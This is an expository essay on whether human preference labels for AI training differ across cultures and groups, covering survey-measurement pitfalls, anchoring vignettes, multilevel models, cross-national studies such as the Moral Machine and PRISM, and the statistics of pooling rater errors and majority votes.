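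### Comparing oneself with compatriots

A man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall will probably call himself tall in a country where the average man is 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 may call himself short where the average is 6 feet. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) uses this example to explain the reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves against others in their own group. (A Likert scale typically runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) The effect can hide or reverse a real difference between groups, and it distorts comparisons more the further apart the groups are.

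Psychologists commonly describe East Asians as more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires often fail to show it. Heine and colleagues reviewed 76 comparisons and found 42 in the expected direction and 34 in the opposite one, which is no better than chance. They then asked 14 academics who specialised in Japan, none of them psychologists, whether each of 23 statements about independence and reliance on others was more typical of Japanese people or North Americans. For every statement, most answers went in the expected direction.

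Next, they gave a questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each person answered it once with no comparison specified, once comparing themselves with "most Japanese" and once comparing themselves with "most North Americans". The expected difference was weak when no comparison was specified, strong when people compared themselves with the other culture, and slightly reversed when they compared themselves with their own.

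Heine and colleagues recognised that stereotypes could explain this result. A Canadian who wrongly believes that Japanese people are conformist will feel independent by comparison. The researchers therefore used existing data to compare groups within one country, who presumably judge themselves by similar standards. Canadians of European descent described themselves as more independent and less interdependent than Canadians of Asian descent did. Japanese students who had spent time in the West also described themselves as more independent and less interdependent than those who had not. The pattern did not hold between the two countries, as Canadians scored higher than Japanese people on both independence and interdependence.

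The reference-group effect would produce this pattern, but other explanations could also account for it. Canadians may have scored higher on both scales because they agree with statements more readily. Students who choose to go abroad may already be more independent than those who stay, regardless of how Japan and the West differ. The psychologist David Matsumoto, and separately Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka, had instead concluded from the missing difference that the questionnaires were right and the popular view of Japan was wrong.

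A direct test needs an outside measure of what people are rating. The preprint *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* uses national wealth. If people judged their social status only against their compatriots, average ratings should not depend on how rich the country is. In two large international surveys, people in richer countries rated themselves considerably higher. This rules out an extreme version of the effect, which Heine and colleagues had not proposed. They allowed that people also judge themselves without comparison, and a partial effect would weaken the relationship between national wealth and self-rated status without removing it.

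Health surveys suggest the opposite. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen on the Indian states of Kerala and Bihar. People in Kerala live longest and report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where medical care is poor, report the least. The size of the effect probably depends on whether people know how others live. Raters scoring the politeness of a chatbot's answer may well judge it by local manners, without knowing what counts as polite elsewhere.

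### Different readings of the same question

Ghafouri and colleagues give three readings of "helpful": informative, emotionally supportive, and easy to act on. A rater who always reads it as "informative" will pass every consistency test, because they have a stable preference and report it accurately. But they are answering a different question from raters who read "helpful" another way.

In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), for example, raters scored how culturally appropriate AI answers were for Arab users, from 1 to 5. Each of the 50 items with the most disagreement received both a 1 and a 5, and the raters' written reasons were nearly always coherent. Most often, one rater thought an appropriate answer should take an explicit Arab-Islamic stance, and another thought it should give an even-handed account. Raters can make up coherent reasons afterwards, as choice blindness experiments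 showed, but carelessness is unlikely to divide them so often over the same question.

It is harder to tell whether these raters understood "appropriate" differently or wanted different kinds of answer. A researcher could ask both of them how even-handed the answer is, then which kind of answer they would want to receive. If they agree on both questions, they had only read "appropriate" differently. If they agree that the answer is even-handed but want different kinds of answer, they have different preferences.

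### Testing for measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. The standard test requires several questions about one quality. For helpfulness, raters might score how useful, how clear and how complete an answer is. The analyst then assumes that each score comes from an unobserved level of helpfulness, h:

score = τ + λh + error

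Here λ is how much the score on this question rises when h rises by one unit, and τ is the score when h is zero. The analyst fits the model in both groups and adds restrictions one at a time.

1. The same questions go together in both groups. If "complete" has nothing to do with the other two questions in group Y, the groups do not share one idea of helpfulness.
2. Each question has the same λ in both groups. The analyst can then compare relationships, such as how strongly helpfulness depends on length in each group.
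3. Each question also has the same τ. Only then can the analyst compare the groups' averages.

Suppose the translator chose a stricter word for "clear" in group Y's language, so people in group Y score clarity one point lower at the same h. The model will fit noticeably worse when the analyst forces τ to be equal across groups for that question. The analyst can then drop the question or let its τ differ between groups.

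The test can't detect a habit that affects every question equally. If group Y scores everything one point lower out of modesty, and each λ is 1, the data will look the same as if Y found the answers one unit less helpful. The model will fit perfectly and attribute the gap to h. The test also can't be run on the usual preference label, which is the answer to a single question.

A related method looks for differential item functioning (DIF), a term from educational testing. A test question has DIF if equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. King and colleagues note that the term replaced "item bias", partly to avoid a political argument. For preference labels, an analyst could match raters from X and Y who give the same average score to 30 answers, then check whether they score one particular answer differently. If raters in Y score a joking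 answer two points lower than their matches in X, the groups are responding differently to something about that answer.

The matching assumes that the other 29 answers are free of DIF on average. But when the analyst tests the next answer, the joking one joins the set that is assumed to be fair. King and colleagues call this internally inconsistent. Preference labels are harder still to analyse because, unlike a maths test, they have no correct answers. The analysis would flag the joking answer whether Group Y misread the joke or understood it and disliked jokes about insomnia.

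### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues proposed measuring people's standards directly, using short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They also asked the same question about five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. These ranged from Alison, whose neighbours were about to vote in a candidate who had promised to address the problem, to Moses, who could not vote and suffered in silence. Because Moses has the same amount of say whoever reads about him, any systematic difference in how people rate him comes from how they use the scale.

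The surveys covered 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party in an election that observers called free and fair, yet the Mexican respondents reported having less say than the Chinese respondents. King and colleagues then replaced each respondent's self-rating with its position among that respondent's ratings of the vignette characters, such as below Moses, level with Moses, or between Moses and the next character up. Mexico then ranked above China, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had put themselves below Moses.

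The same idea applies to groups X and Y. Suppose both also rate a fixed reference answer about sleep.

| | Long answer | Reference answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 7.8 | 8.0 | −0.2 |
| Group Y | 6.1 | 6.0 | +0.1 |

Judging by the raw scores, X likes the long answer more. Relative to the reference, Y does. Subtraction is enough if Y merely scores everything lower, but Y may also use a narrower part of the scale. A second, weaker reference answer allows a correction for both. If z₁ and z₂ are a group's scores for the weak and the strong reference, and y is its score for the long answer, then the adjusted score is

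(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

which puts the weak reference at 0 and the strong one at 1. If X rates the weak reference 3 and Y rates it 4, the long answer gets 0.96 from X and 1.05 from Y.

The method rests on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the thing being measured. It would fail if people applied a stricter standard for "a lot of say" to themselves than to Alison. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands each vignette the same way, apart from random error. It would fail if some readers thought Alison got results through elections and others thought she used personal connections.

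Both assumptions often fail. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested them against objective measures of mobility and cognition in adults aged 50 and over in eight countries in Africa and Asia. Neither assumption held between countries, although vignette equivalence held within some. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, also describe violations as common and test pictures as a replacement for text.

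Vignette equivalence is even harder to satisfy with preference labels. The person in a health vignette can walk a certain distance whatever readers think, but a reference answer is only as likeable as people find it. If X gave the reference an 8 because people in X love its formal tone, the adjustment would treat a real preference as a response style and subtract it. Provided raters use the scale consistently, the adjusted scores do show that X slightly prefers the reference to the long answer and that Y slightly prefers the long answer. But they show that Y likes the long answer more than X does only if both groups like the reference equally.

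An alternative is to check raters against a standard from outside the group. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a rater's harm scores rise with the severity of the violation, without assuming that a 3 means the same thing to everyone. They compared each rater either with trained raters who follow written guidelines or with the rest of the crowd. For one measure, they grouped the items by the score a rater gave them and checked whether the share of violations goes up with each score. For the other, they calculated how well the scores separate violations from everything else.

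How a rater uses the scale still affects the results somewhat. On a scale from 0 to 4, a rater who gives every violation a 4 and everything else a 0 separates the two perfectly, but gets only two thirds of the maximum on the first measure, because unused scores add nothing in the formula. A low result can also mean that the rater disagrees with the guidelines, so Mishra and colleagues advise interpreting it in light of the chosen standard.

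### What comparisons remove

Pairwise comparisons remove the effect of scale habits without any adjustment. A generous rater might score the long and short answers 9 and 8, a strict one 5 and 4, and one who favors extreme scores 10 and 1, but all three would choose the long answer. As long as raters give higher scores to the answers they think are better, these habits don't affect which one they choose.

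Asking raters to compare answers doesn't ensure that they interpret the question the same way. Raters in X may take "more helpful" to mean "more informative" and choose the long answer about sleep, while raters in Y take it to mean "easier to act on tonight" and choose the short one. The labels would then differ sharply between the groups even if everyone would rather receive the same answer.

### Splitting the variation

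Even a real difference between groups may reveal little about individuals. Multilevel models measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from each source. In its simplest form, the model writes a rating as

score = overall average + item effect + rater effect + residual

The item effect is how much higher or lower an item scores than average, and the rater effect is how generous a rater is. The analyst estimates the variance of each, then adds the raters' demographic group or culture to the model and sees how much the variance between raters shrinks.

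*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) applied this method to several sets of safety ratings. Adding demographic factors improved the fit in all but two datasets, though it reduced the variance between raters by only 5.25% on average. A large dataset can reveal even a small effect with near certainty.

Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores, and the difference between the groups accounts for 5% of the variance between raters. If we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the group that is more generous on average will be the more generous rater about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. A developer who used the group average to predict one member's ratings would hardly do better than one who ignored the group.

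Broad categories may also be the wrong ones. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) divides agreement within a group by agreement with outsiders, so a ratio of 1 means the group makes no difference. Among groups defined by age, gender or ethnicity alone, the highest ratio was 1.11, for Black raters. Several groups defined by both age and ethnicity had higher ratios. These narrower groups contain fewer raters, however, which makes chance patterns more likely. For this reason, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) uses Bayesian multilevel models, which give a range of plausible values for each group's effect.

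The simple model's rater effect mixes leniency with real approval, so the variance can't show which of them differs between groups. Its overall group effect also misses differences that cancel out. If group X gives the long answer 8 and the short one 6, while group Y gives the long one 6 and the short one 8, both groups average 7. To find this difference, the analyst has to let each item's effect vary between groups. To separate a rater's own taste for an item from noise, the analyst also needs the same rater to score that item more than once.

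### Whether a group shares one set of answers

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask people about their culture without knowing the right answers. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced what is now called cultural consensus theory, which uses the pattern of agreement between people to infer both the answers and how well each person knows them. The paper describes a study in which James Boster led Aguaruna people in Peru through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc. People who agreed more with others also agreed more with their own earlier answers, which supports the idea that agreement reflects knowledge.

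The model makes three assumptions. There is one correct answer to each question for the whole group, people answer independently, and each person has the same chance, D, of knowing any of the answers. People who don't know an answer guess evenly among L options. Two people with chances D₁ and D₂ therefore give the same answer with probability

D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

Suppose three people answer a long list of true-or-false questions. The first agrees with the second 86% of the time and with the third 81.5% of the time, and the second and third agree 78% of the time. Correcting for lucky guesses gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, each the product of two people's chances of knowing an answer. Then D₁² is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56, or 0.81, so the first person knows 90% of the answers. The others know 80% and 70%. Achen estimated the reliability of survey questions from three correlations in much the same way.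 With these estimates, the analyst can give more weight to knowledgeable people when inferring the answers. Romney and colleagues report good results in familiar subjects with as few as four people.

For studying group differences, the most useful part of the model is its check that people share a single set of answers. If people share one set, every pair should agree more often than chance, apart from sampling error. If a group contains two factions with opposite answers, people in different factions will agree less often than chance, and the model doesn't apply. Analysts usually run a factor analysis of the agreement between people and, by convention, look for a first factor at least three times as large as the second.

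The theory suits questions about shared norms, such as which of two answers people here would consider more polite. It suits personal preferences less well, because a rater with firm but unusual tastes will look ignorant and get little weight. Shared answering habits can also lead the analyst to overestimate how much a group knows. For example, if everyone in the group says "true" when unsure, they will agree more often than the model predicts from guessing.

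### A study that could separate the sources

No single method separates all four sources, but a study can combine several. To compare X and Y, researchers would recruit people the same way in both places and record age, education and anything else likely to affect their judgements. Ideally, they would take two separate samples from each place. If two samples from X differ as much as samples from X and Y do, the difference between X and Y may come from recruitment.

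Every rater would score a common set of reference answers, from poor to excellent. The researchers would mix these in at random without marking them, since a labelled reference can become an anchor. Some answers would appear twice, far apart, to measure noise. Other raters in each group would compare the same answers in pairs. If the groups give different ratings but make the same choices, they probably differ in how they use the scale or in overall level, rather than in which answers they prefer.

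The wording needs separate checks. Chen and colleagues had bilingual researchers write their questionnaire in English, Chinese and Japanese at the same time. A more common method is back-translation, in which a second translator puts the translated question back into the original language so that researchers can spot changes in meaning. Researchers can also randomly assign bilingual raters to one of the languages. If their scores depend on the language, part of the gap between the groups may come from the wording. To help separate how raters interpret "helpful" from what they prefer, researchers can ask how informative, kind and easy to follow an answer is, and then which answer the rater would rather receive.

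Each item needs several raters from each group, because with only one per group, a difference between the groups can't be distinguished from a difference between two individuals. The number of raters needed depends on the size of the gap. In the example, the long answer's score relative to the reference differed by 0.3 points between X and Y. If this relative score has a standard deviation of 2 points within each group, ten raters per group give a standard error of about 0.9, three times the gap. Reducing the standard error to 0.15, half the gap, would require about 360 raters per group.

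## How much preferences differ between cultures and groups

If Americans liked the short answer about sleep and Indians liked the long plan, an average of all their labels would describe neither group's preference, and the third premise of the argument for pooling would be false. Groups might also differ in their biases, for instance if only one of them tended to favour whichever answer came first. A developer would want to respect differences in what people want but correct for differences in bias.

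### Moral dilemmas around the world

The largest set of preference judgements from many countries concerns driverless cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website where visitors saw a car with failed brakes and chose who should die. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The dilemmas differed in nine ways, including the number of victims and their age, sex and social status. The site collected 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

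The researchers expressed each preference as a difference between two probabilities. The chance of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the chance of sparing old ones, so roughly 75% of choices between young and old favoured the young. The other two strong preferences were for sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer.

The researchers grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. The same clusters appeared among visitors who used only the pictures,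 so translation doesn't explain them.

The clusters give little idea of how large the differences are, because the researchers standardised the preferences first. If the preference for the young ranged only from 0.45 to 0.53 across countries, standardising would make the countries at the two ends look as far apart as if the range had been 0.1 to 0.9. Small samples also add noise. The smallest national sample had 101 visitors, and a session of 13 dilemmas included two that focused on age. If each visitor completed one session, the standard error of that country's preference for the young would be about 0.06.

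Among the 492,921 people who filled in an optional survey, age, education, gender, income, politics and religion had little effect on preferences, each changing them by less than 0.1. Both men and women favoured sparing female characters, women by 0.06 more. None of the six traits divided people into groups with opposite preferences.

Visitors to the site chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample doesn't represent each country's population and is closer to the internet users who might buy a driverless car. This could make countries look too similar, if such people resemble one another everywhere, or too different, if the site attracted students in one country and engineers in another. Such differences between countries' visitors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the results match other data about the countries. For example, the closer a country's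 answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, were to American answers, the closer its moral choices tended to be to American choices (a correlation of 0.49).

Another objection is that real drivers never face a choice between two certain deaths. *How does the method change what we measure?* describes such forced choices as the typical method in the field, and says their purpose is not to provide a blueprint for cars. Visitors can't say that social status should be irrelevant, but because the site varied the characters at random, those who ignore status will spare rich and poor equally often, and the results will correctly show no preference. The forced choice is a bigger problem for predicting what people would accept once real cars had killed someone.

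*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports that Japanese respondents had a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians than British respondents did, and describes this as consistent with the Moral Machine's division between East and West. However, Awad and colleagues found that the preference for pedestrians was one of only two that hardly differed between clusters, so Japan may be unusual within its own cluster.

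The researchers also used the Moral Machine site to collect answers to three classic trolley problems, reported in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. In each, someone can sacrifice one person to save five, for instance by diverting a runaway railway car or by pushing a man off a footbridge. People in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, but countries differed considerably in how acceptable they found each one. Two countries can therefore rank the sacrifices identically and still give different answers to a yes-or-no question about whether one of them is acceptable.

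### Which chatbot people prefer

PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings, was designed to reveal differences between raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, and the researchers asked for some about their values or something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

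The models' ranking depended on who scored them. One model ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, another ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a third ranked seven places higher in Africa. Such shifts are not necessarily cultural, since the ranking of the top ten models also changed a great deal between random samples of 100 participants.

Participants in different regions also asked about different topics. Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region, and some models did much better on controversial topics than on ordinary ones. A model could therefore rank higher in one region because of what people there asked, even if people everywhere would have given each answer the same score. The researchers reduced this problem by using participants who had equal numbers of ordinary, value-related and controversial conversations,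 but topics could still differ between regions within each type.

Some differences remained even when participants asked nearly the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and they still disagreed about the answers. In the census-matched American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but participants still preferred another model more than half the time.

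Kirk and colleagues then tested how much it matters who chooses the model. They drew groups of participants from the British and American samples, picked each group's highest-rated model, and calculated how well that model would suit other people. In the United States, models picked by 100 men tended to suit the population less well than models picked by 100 people from the full sample. Models picked by 100 white participants suited the population slightly better on average, but suited non-white participants worse.

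PRISM probably understates differences between countries. Everyone in it spoke English and did paid tasks online, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Indian participants recruited this way may be more like British participants than most Indians are.

### The same answers in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, avoided several of these problems by showing the same answers to nationally representative samples. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel or writing advice, and chose the best of four answers to each. One answer was a language model's default, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and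 a balance between them.

Most of the prompts used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on self-expression. For example, someone who mentions a bereavement might receive an answer about the support of faith or a secular one about taking time to heal. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores.

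Within every country, people's averages were widely spread around the middle of both dimensions, but the five countries' distributions looked much alike. The researchers conclude that these dimensions do not explain differences between countries on everyday prompts. They suspect the prompts are the reason. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions come from questions about God, abortion and national pride, which give people more to disagree about than a request for a packing list.

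The spread within countries is partly noise. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or seven per dimension if they were equally common. The main analysis dropped every choice of the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, which leaves a typical American with fewer than three choices per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would typically score about 0.25 from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. A country of such people would also produce a distribution with a single peak in the centre.

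Noise is unlikely to explain all of the spread. In an earlier exploratory study with about 200 people per country, the researchers asked participants to write the answers they would like to receive, and the same two dimensions stood out. Someone who writes a religious answer unprompted is not just clicking at random. But measuring the real spread would require giving the same people the same choices again.

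The countries differed in how often people chose the default answer: 61% in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. These differences could reflect taste, the quality of the translations (the answers were first written in English), or carelessness, since random clicking would produce 25%. But if careful Indian respondents chose the default as often as Americans did, 72% of the Indian answers would have to be random clicks to produce the 35% figure, so some of the difference is probably real.

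Zhang and colleagues also released a separate preference dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same countries. At least ten raters labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare people's judgements of the same answers. In PRISM, by contrast, each rater mostly judged answers to their own prompts.

### Why some studies find little difference

In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025), 57 people compared harmful AI answers with versions that another model had rewritten to remove the harm. They preferred the rewritten answer 66.8% of the time, and their location, first language and experience made no significant difference overall.

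Native English speakers chose the rewritten answer 69% of the time and other participants 64%, but this is weak evidence that the groups agreed. Even if we treat all 684 labels as independent, the data are compatible with native speakers choosing it anywhere from 3 points less often to 12 points more often than the others. All the participants worked for one multinational company and most had experience with AI, so they may have been more alike than their nationalities suggest.

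Candello and colleagues do report a difference on questions about fairness, where non-native speakers were 85% less likely than native speakers to choose the rewritten answer. This must refer to odds rather than probability, because participants as a whole chose it 88% of the time. If so, native speakers chose it roughly 96% of the time and non-native speakers 77%, so large majorities of both groups still preferred it. The content of the question mattered far more. On three questions meant to test whether the rewriting had removed the harm, 98% of participants chose the rewritten answer about moral values, 90% chose the one about self-defence and only 9% chose the one about patriotism.

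In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) studied a task on which one might expect cultures to differ more. They translated summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries into 14 languages and asked three people per version to write the moral of the story. They then used language models to measure how similar the morals were in meaning. Morals written in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Those written in the same language were only 0.011 more similar, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

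The measure may be too crude to detect a real difference. Wu and Piper give the example of a fable in which a hardworking ant refuses to feed a grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those with resources should share. Two morals can also use similar words to recommend opposite things. With three readers per version, the experiment mainly shows that people who share a language still draw very different lessons from the same story.

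Preference data can also hide differences between groups when the answers offered to raters are too similar. A religious rater can't choose a religious answer if none is offered. Zhang and colleagues found that when they generated four answers to a prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. A dataset made in the usual way could therefore make people's preferences look more alike than they are.

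Large group differences are therefore most likely when the question concerns religion, politics or morality, the answers really differ, and the samples represent whole populations. Many datasets meet only one or two of these conditions. The five-country survey suggests that everyday prompts may produce little difference between countries even when the other two conditions hold.

### When people follow their own preference

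A rater may know what their culture expects and want something else. To measure the two separately, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (*Whose Norms?*, 2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about situations where a custom conflicts with a preference. For instance, a guest at a dinner in India wants to eat while the food is hot but is expected to wait for the host. Participants said what they would do as the guest and what would be socially appropriate.

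Brazilian and Indian participants were more willing to follow the preference themselves than they thought was appropriate. British participants showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Americans and South Africans instead held themselves to the custom more strictly than they thought society would. All these gaps were modest. The country where the scene took place predicted people's answers best, followed by the participant's own country. Age and gender had no significant effect.

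People agreed least about scenes set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more nuance in familiar customs. Another possibility is that nearly everyone follows local customs abroad to be safe, but some feel free to ignore them at home, so answers about home vary more. Either way, asking only local raters about a local custom does not guarantee a single answer.

The study had only about 40 people per country, so differences between particular countries are uncertain. Participants also had to imagine wanting the food hot, because a language model had invented the preferences. People who really wanted it hot might act differently. The distinction between custom and preference still matters for labels, because a rater asked which answer is "better" may report the custom, their own preference or a mixture of the two.

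### Whether people everywhere share the same biases

Most of what psychologists know about biases comes from studying a narrow part of humanity. In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan called these people WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cited an analysis of leading psychology journals in which 96% of the participants came from countries with 12% of the world's population.

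One review showed that even basic findings can vary between cultures. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with arrowheads pointing outwards looks shorter than an equal line with arrowheads pointing inwards. American students saw the two lines as equal only when the first was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly fooled. The review does not show that every bias varies this much, so researchers have to test each one separately.

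Kai Ruggeri and colleagues tested prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks, in 19 countries. In one of the original experiments from 1979, 80% of people preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred the gamble. This switch is called the reflection effect. For a 2020 paper, Ruggeri and colleagues put the original questions to 4,098 people. They reproduced 12 of the 13 contrasts that the theory predicts, though often in weaker form.

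These effects vary in strength. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* cites a study of 53 nations that found substantial differences in measured attitudes to risk. That study reported the reflection effect in 94% of its Italian participants, but the effect had largely disappeared in the newer paper's own data, collected during periods of great uncertainty. Attitudes to risk may therefore vary as much over time within one country as they do between countries.

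Smaller studies also find that the basic patterns are widespread. *Parsing cultural impacts on regret and risk* reports that the prospect of regret influenced gambling choices in Iran, China and the United Kingdom, although only 117 people took part. *Unbiased assessment of disease surveillance utilities* found that participants were, as usual, cautious about unlikely losses and took risks over likely ones, with no significant difference by country of origin.

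Preferences about when to receive money show a similar pattern. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) gave 13,629 people in 61 countries choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. They looked for five anomalies, including a special attraction to immediate payment and a tendency to discount small sums more steeply than large ones. The anomalies appeared consistently around the world, but how long people were willing to wait varied with economic inequality and financial circumstances.

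*Universal time preference* combines several international surveys and finds the most patience in English-speaking countries and in central and northern Europe. Its index correlates at 0.89 with one survey's patience measure across 76 countries, though some of that agreement follows from how the index was built. Greater patience is not necessarily better judgement, since someone who expects high inflation or needs to pay the rent has a good reason to take the money now. The anomalies are closer to biases, because they make a person's choices inconsistent with one another.

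These replications involve money, and none tests whether a preference for long answers, confident answers or the answer shown first differs between countries. Recruiting raters from more countries will not remove those biases if they are as widespread as the reflection effect. If their strength varies between countries, the pooled result will depend on how many raters come from each country.

### How much of the disagreement groups explain

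When a label records a choice as yes or no, the share of its variation that group membership explains is

variance of the group percentages / p(1 − p)

where p is the overall proportion who said yes. For the default answers in the five-country survey, the percentages run from 35% to 61% and average 49%. Their variance is 0.0075, and p(1 − p) is 0.25, so country explains about 3% of the variation. Someone who had to guess whether a given person chose the default answer would be right 51% of the time without knowing the person's country, and 57% of the time knowing it.

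| Choice | Groups | Percentage choosing it | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer (Zhang and colleagues) | Five countries | 35% to 61% | 3% |
| Rewritten answer, all questions (Candello and colleagues) | Native English speakers and others | 69% and 64% | 0.2% |
| Rewritten answer, fairness questions (Candello and colleagues) | Native English speakers and others | about 96% and 77% | about 8% |

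Other group traits, such as age and gender, usually explain less of the variation in preferences than country does. In the Moral Machine, the difference of 0.06 between men and women accounts for at most about 0.4% of the variation in whether people spared a female character. In the study by Borah and colleagues, the effects of age and gender were too small to distinguish from zero. These results are for single traits, not combinations.

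Most of the variation is therefore within groups, though some of it is noise rather than real differences between individuals. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* used a multilevel analysis that allows for noise and found that demographic factors explained 5% of the variance between raters. The remaining 95% or so was between people with the same recorded traits.

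A group difference that explains little of the variation in preferences can still change a pooled result. The default answer would win an absolute majority in the United States, Italy and France but not in Brazil or India. The result of pooling the labels would therefore depend on how many raters came from each country, even though country poorly predicts an individual rater's choice.

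## Whether errors cancel when many raters are pooled

Pooling can fail even when all raters want the same thing. Suppose that every rater, on reflection, would give the long answer about sleep the same score, v. Each rater still makes mistakes, and these cancel only if they have no common direction (the second premise) and are independent (the fourth). Some individual irrationality therefore averages out in a large crowd, but people often make this claim without the conditions. A short calculation shows which errors cancel and which remain.

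### The error of an average

We can write rater i's score as

xᵢ = v + b + c + uᵢ

As before, b is the bias that all raters share. The rest of the error now has two parts. The first, c, is a mistake shared only within one batch, such as the effect of a badly worded instruction sheet. The second, uᵢ, is particular to one judgement. The c and the uᵢ are zero on average and unrelated to one another.

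Let s² be the variance of c + uᵢ, and let r be the correlation between the errors of two raters in the same batch. The shared mistake then has variance rs², and the individual part has variance (1 − r)s². Averaging n scores leaves b and c as they were and divides the variance of the individual part by n. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose the shared bias b is 0.3, the standard deviation s of each rater's error around that bias is 1, and the correlation r between raters' errors is 0.1. The squared error is then 1.09 for one rater, 0.28 for ten and 0.20 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.19, however many raters are pooled, because the bias contributes 0.09 and the shared mistake contributes 0.10. Going from one rater to ten removes about three quarters of the original error, and all further raters together remove less than a tenth of it.

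The two remaining parts need different remedies. Suppose the developer splits the hundred raters into ten batches and gives each batch its own independently written instructions. The shared mistakes partly cancel between batches, and the squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.11. The bias still contributes 0.09 of that, because it is the same in every batch.

The usual 95% confidence interval, which treats the hundred errors as independent, extends about 0.19 points either side of the average. If the errors are normally distributed, this interval will contain v only about 30% of the time. An analyst can't detect this from the raters' scores, because b and c move all of them together and leave the spread between them unchanged.

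### Majority votes

Pairwise comparisons give a right or wrong label instead of a score. The best-known result about pooling such labels is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that every voter has the same chance p of choosing correctly, and that voters err independently. If p is above one half, a majority vote among three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches zero.

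For 101 raters, the chance that the majority is right is the probability that at least 51 of them are:

Σ C(101, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of 101. When each rater is right 60% of the time, this comes to about 98%. When each is right 45% of the time, it comes to about 16%, and with 1,001 such raters it is less than one in a thousand.

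A fairly small bias can move raters from one side of the 50% threshold to the other. In the Bradley-Terry model, raters who would choose the better answer 55% of the time will choose it only 45% of the time if bias adds 0.4 to the worse answer's score.

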